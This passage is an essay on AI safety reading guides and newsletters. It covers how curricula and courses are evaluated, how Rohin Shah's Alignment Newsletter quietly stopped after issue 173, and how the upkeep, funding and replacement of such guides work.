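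CeSIA counts how many people use its textbook. In 2025 it reported more than 550 students a year in specialised AI safety programmes, and said that institutions reuse the book semester after semester. Repeat use is better evidence than a first adoption because those teachers have seen how a class gets on with the book, but it does not show what the students learned.

In a discussion of the audit, a member of MATS's staff argued against allocating places by lottery because the programme depends on unpaid mentors who want to choose the best applicants, and because results might take 6 to 18 months, a long time for people who expect AGI within a few years. He also said that MATS mainly aims to get people into the field faster, so counting only those who would never have entered it without the programme misses much of the benefit. The audit's author replied that her proposed comparison of applicants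 near the cut-off would not change who got a place. An evaluator could also use it to test the claim about speed, by comparing how long accepted and rejected applicants took to find their first job in the field.

These objections are weak when applied to a reading course. BlueDot's facilitators do not pick individual participants as research partners, and making some equally qualified applicants wait a few months for a later round would do them little harm. A lottery for places in an oversubscribed round would show whether the course itself helps people progress faster.

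### What liking, use and career change can establish

Nobody has followed the same readers from a first text to a later job, so the results don't show that a researcher who likes a text will go on to find a guide useful and then change career. Each result comes from a different group. Gates and Burns asked randomly chosen conference authors, most of Filan's respondents were already interested in alignment, and BlueDot followed people who had applied for a course.

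Ratings of how much readers liked a text are the quickest to collect and help most with a narrow question, such as which of two articles to send to a colleague. They also help rule texts out, because a researcher who hates an introduction is unlikely to ask for more. But they are a poor way to design a whole course. If Ngo had kept only what Gates and Burns's participants liked, he would have cut Carlsmith's account of why people might build power-seeking systems, which was a step in the argument he wanted his own participants to examine.

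Self-reported usefulness is better for deciding whom a guide suits. For example, paid researchers gave Filan's podcast 3.3 as a recommendation to peers but 1.9 as a recommendation to newcomers, a difference that an average would have hidden. But people often cannot tell which of the many things they read made them understand something, and they may credit whatever they enjoyed most.

Career change is the hardest outcome to fake, but it takes the longest to measure. Counting career changes also misses much of what a guide for academics might achieve. A professor who reads the Alignment Newsletter, adds a week on alignment to an existing course and starts refereeing papers on it has not changed jobs, and BlueDot would probably not have counted them among its 123. Even a career change adds less to the field than it seems if someone equally good would otherwise have taken the job.

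None of these studies tested understanding directly. Field came closest, but only asked people how well they thought they knew a term. A curator could instead ask readers to explain the difference between outer and inner alignment in their own words before and after the relevant readings, and have someone mark the answers without knowing when each was written. A rating out of 10 for the readings would not have revealed the confusion that AGISF participants reported about this distinction.

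## Keeping a guide up to date, handing it over or closing it

When Filan opened his survey in June 2022, the Alignment Newsletter had published nothing since January and would publish only two more issues. The paid alignment researchers who rated it still thought highly of it. A curator may not have time to continue even a well-rated guide. When a curator stops, the guide usually stays online and newcomers keep finding it.

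### How the Alignment Newsletter stopped

By April 2019, Shah had replaced his original six-month commitment to the newsletter with a rolling commitment to write it for at least three more months, as long as most other people thought it was valuable. If he decided to stop, he would write for another three months and use the time to work out what should happen to it. He thought a newsletter could fairly close if nobody wanted to read it, but not because its author had lost motivation.

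He never promised an issue every week. In early 2019 he fell more than a week behind and did not consider this a mistake, because he wanted to be free to put more urgent work first. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he was puzzled to have reached only issue 145, when a weekly newsletter would have reached 157. This was partly because he had published fortnightly in the summer of 2019, which he had forgotten.

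The newsletter slowed further after that. Issue 171 came out on 23 January 2022, going by the dates in the audio version, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*. That makes 26 issues in about 41 weeks, or one every 11 days. No new issue then appeared for more than five months.

Issue 172 of the Alignment Newsletter, dated 5 July in the podcast feed, opens with an apology from Shah. He had been very busy, and he added, "Realistically, I was also a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but would not commit to a weekly schedule. The issue has no research summaries, only three announcements and nine job advertisements that had not yet expired, one of them for a postdoc with David Krueger. One announcement is for an anonymous survey on alignment resources, probably Filan's.

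Issue 173 followed on 21 July and looked like a return to normal, with long summaries and an opinion. Its two highlights were papers on language models from DeepMind, where Shah worked. Issue 173 was apparently the last. It was still the latest entry in Shah's index of issues on LessWrong in November 2025 and in the podcast feed in February 2026. My Podcast Data's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, a page of statistics from June 2026, also lists it as the latest episode. Shah does not seem to have announced that the newsletter was ending.

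Shah's three-month rule was sensible, but it depended on his deciding to stop. A busy person who means to write the next issue soon hasn't decided to stop, and in July 2022 Shah still expected to continue. He may also have dropped the rule by then, since he had described it more than three years earlier. A rule tied to the calendar would have been more reliable, such as posting a note to say so whenever three months passed without an issue.

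Nobody else was in a good position to take over. By 2021 Georg Arndt and Sawyer Bernath were handling publication and organisation, which freed Shah to write but did not help when he had nothing for them to publish. Shah had by then turned the newsletter into a selection based on his own views, which another editor could not easily have continued, though several people could probably have learned to run the spreadsheet and the script.

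### Old summaries and copies of them

The spreadsheet behind the newsletter stayed online. Shah linked to it in issue 172 as a record of every summary the newsletter had carried, and his LessWrong index still had the link in November 2025. New summaries probably stopped when the issues did, though Shah may have kept adding links without summaries.

A summary can describe a paper correctly and still mislead someone who reads it years later. In 2021 Shah titled issue 165 "When large models are more likely to lie". It covered TruthfulQA, a benchmark on which larger models had repeated more misconceptions than smaller ones. In issue 173 he reported that DeepMind's Gopher models did better on the benchmark as they got larger, up to 280 billion parameters. This surprised him, because the benchmark's designers had meant it to show the opposite.

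Issue 173 also updated an older entry on how developers should spend computing power. Suppose a developer has a computing budget C and has to choose the number of parameters in a model, N, and the amount of training data, D. Researchers describe the best choices as

N = k₁Cᵃ and D = k₂Cᵇ, where a + b = 1

The exponents add up to 1 because the computation needed is proportional to the product of model size N and data D. A paper that Shah had covered in issue 87 put a, the exponent for model size, at 0.74. On that estimate, a developer with ten times the budget should train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, whose paper was a highlight of issue 173, estimated a at about 0.5, so the model and the data should each be 3.2 times as large. Anyone who found only the older entry in the spreadsheet would get the older advice. The newsletter published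 no corrections of this kind after July 2022.

Copies of the summaries can also go out of date. AI Safety Papers, an app for exploring a database of safety research, reproduced summaries from the newsletter. Shah thought readers might prefer it to his spreadsheet for searching back issues, but he warned that it did not update automatically and covered the newsletter only up to a certain date. An academic who looked up a recent paper in the app and found nothing might wrongly conclude that alignment researchers had ignored it. Shah also asked the developer to link each summary to its original issue so that people could read the opinions. Some entries mentioned "the previous summary", which made no sense outside that issue. The developer thought adding the links was feasible but said it would require additions to the database.

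### Who notices that a guide has stopped

Regular readers can tell when the emails stop coming, but newcomers depend on descriptions that other people may not have revised for years. The Alignment Forum's page about newsletters has text from September 2020 that still describes Shah's newsletter as weekly. His own index also described it as weekly in November 2025. In June 2025, the EA Forum's page on the newsletter stated that Shah "continues to run it". In January 2026, Shah's profile on an effective altruism site still mentioned, in the present tense, that he wrote summaries for the newsletter.

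Someone who subscribes because of these descriptions loses very little. The greater risk is that a newcomer treats the back issues, which end four months before the release of ChatGPT, as an overview of the field.

In 2019 Shah received a comment on the newsletter's content only about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague, so few readers would have asked him about a missing issue. BlueDot heard about problems even when it didn't look for them, because its participants met every week and rated what they read.

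Other newsletters have stopped or slowed down, some more clearly than others. Quintin Pope, who summarised batches of alignment papers on the Alignment Forum, called his first two roundups "week 1" and "week 2". The third and fourth have only a number and a subject, which suggests that he had given up the weekly schedule. MIRI's newsletter apparently stopped in July 2022 too, but it returned, and the Alignment Forum carries its April 2024 issue. An institute with staff and a mailing list can resume a newsletter after almost two years, so a long gap alone does not show that it has ended.

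The two editors of Future Matters, a newsletter about humanity's long-term future, handled this better. They put the words "pausing Future Matters" in the title of issue 8 on the EA Forum, so anyone who sees a list of the issues learns about the pause without opening one. Shah could have told his readers the same way in a few minutes.

### Notices that also go out of date

80,000 Hours and Ngo told readers that their guides were old. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours explained in a notice above Leike's syllabus that the field had "progressed substantially" since August 2016, and recommended three replacements: the courses from AI Safety Fundamentals, 80,000 Hours' own list of resources, and a collection by AI Safety Support.

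The older notice that recommends CHAI's bibliography remains further down the page, above the reading list. A reader who uses the table of contents to jump to the list may see only this notice and go to a bibliography whose archived copy is about as old as Leike's list.

Ngo's 2022 curriculum for AGISF begins with the word "ARCHIVED". A short note says that this copy is obsolete, that it is online only for reference, and where to find the 2023 curriculum. The text below the note is unchanged, so it still invites people to apply for the round starting in February 2023 and describes Ngo as the curriculum's maintainer. This does little harm, because anyone reading from the top sees the note first.

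Both notices are now outdated because BlueDot has replaced the alignment course they send readers to. Old links to the AI Safety Fundamentals website work only if BlueDot redirects them to its own site.

This is still much better than no notice. A reader in 2026 can see that the recommendations above Leike's syllabus date from 2024 and look for something newer. A curator who closes a guide should probably link to a page that somebody has an ongoing reason to maintain, such as an organisation's list of current courses, rather than to one year's edition.

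Archived copies are useful as records. Ngo's archived copy lets anyone check exactly what participants read in 2022, which would be impossible if he had overwritten the document each year. But a notice on the original does not reach people who use a copy made by someone else. For example, the Toronto student group that copied BlueDot's alignment course would have had to check for itself whether BlueDot still taught it.

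### What full coverage would cost

Early in 2019, Shah and his two volunteers together spent 15 to 20 hours on each issue. The following table is only an illustration, assuming a weekly newsletter and the same time per item as the amount of research grows.

| Research output, compared with early 2019 | Hours a week to keep the same coverage | Hours a year | Coverage if the hours stay at 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
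| Same | 15–20 | 780–1,040 | 100% of the 2019 level |
| Double | 30–40 | 1,560–2,080 | 50% |
| Four times | 60–80 | 3,120–4,160 | 25% |

A single doubling makes the newsletter roughly a full-time job, which agrees with Shah's own estimate. Complete coverage would take more work than the table shows, because the newsletter left out a good deal even in 2019. But one summary could cover several new papers if they made much the same point.

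Readers would also have to spend more time. If the roughly 950 people who opened each issue in 2021 all read for an extra ten minutes, they would spend about 158 hours in total, eight to ten times as long as the extra writing would take. Full coverage is therefore probably a poor goal for an email, even if someone pays for it. It makes more sense for a database, where people look up one paper at a time.

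Choosing what to include takes much less time than summarising it. Sorting 100 papers and posts at Shah's rate of about five minutes each would take a little over eight hours. A curator short of time could stop writing summaries and send a short list of links. Researchers who know the vocabulary would still benefit, but an academic new to the forums would lose the explanations.

### Narrower selection, paid writers and institutions

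Shah's main remedy was to cover less, and it worked for a while. The newsletter continued for more than a year after he described the change, and his summaries became better explanations. But covering less only helps a curator who has too much to write about. It does little if he is tired of writing, and it makes the guide depend more on him.

Paid contributors reduce the load on one person, but new ones have to be recruited constantly. If a weekly issue contained five summaries and contributors left after writing the 20 that Shah asked for, the newsletter would need 13 new people a year. This is again only an illustration, since some would stay longer. Shah chose to let his own scheme run down, so it is not evidence that paying writers fails.

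A newsletter needs a source of funding. In 2019 one commenter suggested that the Alignment Newsletter could apply for a grant or charge readers, as Ben Thompson does for Stratechery, his newsletter on the technology business. The commenter believed Stratechery earned more than a million dollars a year from subscriptions at $10 a month. That would take over 8,300 subscribers, more than three times as many as the Alignment Newsletter had in 2021, when it was free. If 5 per cent of its 2,443 subscribers had paid that price, it would have received about $14,700 a year. Charging would also have put off casual academic readers, who had the least reason to pay. A grant therefore seems the better option, although it has to be renewed.

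The same commenter proposed giving the newsletter to an organisation, preferably an independent one, so that readers wouldn't worry that they were getting DeepMind's view of events. Shah thought that setting up an organisation would be a lot of work for little benefit. He was working at DeepMind by the time of the last issues, and he told readers that the newsletter represented his personal views. The commenter's worry was reasonable, since issue 173 led with two papers from Shah's employer, but nothing in the summaries suggests that he treated them gently for that reason.

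An institution can replace people who leave. BlueDot continued AGISF after Ngo had stopped maintaining it, and Alice Blair now writes the ML Safety Newsletter that Hendrycks started. But an institution may favor some publications over others. The sitemap of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which is for the general public, lists posts from every year between 2023 and 2026, while the Center's technical newsletter continues but appears much less often. Institutional backing also did not prevent a long gap in MIRI's newsletter.

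On this evidence, an institution helps most when the guide is part of its main work. BlueDot exists to run courses and has to revise its readings before the next round. A research organisation can miss several issues of a newsletter without disrupting its other work.

### A review once a year

A yearly review avoids weekly deadlines. One of the best-known early examples was the *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* by a writer called Larks. Shah described an edition covering work from December 2019 to November 2020 in issue 130 of the Alignment Newsletter, *A new AI x-risk podcast, and reviews of the field*. Larks wrote for people choosing which alignment organisation to donate to, so the review summarised many papers and compared each organisation's output with its budget and need for further funding. Shah called it a "mammoth post" and looked forward to it every year.

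A reviewer who waits until the end of the year can see which results other people have built on or failed to reproduce. This would correct a weakness of Shah's selection, which usually left out replications. But if papers appear evenly through the year, readers wait an average of six months to hear about one, and a full year for those published just after the cut-off. A review written for donors also tends to group research by organisation, which is inconvenient for an academic who wants everything on one problem.

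The end of an annual review is also harder to notice. Readers can tell that something has changed when a weekly newsletter misses a month, but they may wait well over a year before realising that an annual review has ended. Larks worked alone, as Shah largely did by the end, so either the review or the newsletter could end if one person's plans changed.

The more recent Shallow review had nine contributors to its 2025 edition. Readers can tell how old it is from the year in the title, which they cannot do with a page called simply "AI safety syllabus". The word "shallow" is also fair warning, because a broad survey can show an academic which research agendas exist and who works on them, but its compilers cannot examine every method as closely as a reviewer would examine one paper.

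### What academic readers can use in 2026

Newer newsletters have taken over some of Shah's work. In AI Safety at the Frontier, Johannes Gasteiger selects what he considers the best safety research on the most advanced models, adding the comment "Obviously, subjective." Each issue covers a month and names one or more papers as the most important. The January 2026 issue included a study of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes blocked attempts to get around the model's safeguards about as well as production systems require, and cost far less to run than a second language model used as the classifier.

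Xerxes Dotiwalla sends out a roughly weekly digest of new preprints, also called AI Safety Papers, and maintains a full list of them. The digest had reached 62 issues, according to Reletter's *AI Safety Papers*. Together, the two newsletters offer a selection of recent papers and a broader supply. But neither is an obvious replacement for Shah's mixture of papers and forum posts. Dotiwalla takes his papers from a preprint server and Gasteiger calls his issues "Paper Highlights", so an academic who relied on them would miss forum work that nobody had written up as a paper.

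Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a newsletter is still running. In June 2026, Reletter's *AI Safety at the Frontier* listed Gasteiger's newsletter as active and monthly, with 29 issues, but dated the latest issue to four months earlier. Either he had missed several months or the directory had not caught up, which is plausible because it had missed an issue of the ML Safety Newsletter.

AISafety.com, a site that collects resources for people interested in the field, tries to solve this with a maintained list. Its team announced in *Top AI safety newsletters, books, podcasts, etc* that the list covers eight formats, from articles to YouTube channels, and that readers can filter it by format. The team promised to keep it current and invited people to suggest additions and removals. A version of the page called *Media channels* has the date of its last update, 11 March 2026, at the top.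 The date is useful and easy to add, but it doesn't show when anyone last checked a particular entry. Readers may also find older pages that still describe Shah's newsletter as weekly instead of finding this list.

Language models can now summarize almost any post or paper on request. For academics reading forum posts, the main attraction is that a model can explain an unfamiliar term at whatever level they need, even in posts that no curator covered. They don't have to rely on someone having 15 hours a week to spend on curation.

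But Shah also pointed readers to posts worth opening, and readers have to know about a post before they can ask a model to summarise it. Shah gave an outsider's opinion too, whereas a model working only from the text has no independent basis for discounting its authors' claims. Shah often asked authors to correct the summaries, which someone using a chatbot will rarely do. A model trained on old web pages about the field may even recommend the Alignment Newsletter as a current source.

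The newsletter's archive would be a good way to test the accuracy of these summaries. Somebody could ask a language model to summarise a random sample of the works in Shah's spreadsheet, remove the names from the model's summaries and the newsletter's, and have the original authors mark the errors in both. The sample should include forum posts as well as papers, because the posts contain more unexplained vocabulary and follow no standard structure. Shah's summaries have been public for years, so it is difficult to guarantee that the model has not had access to them, and a fair test would also need some newly summarised works.
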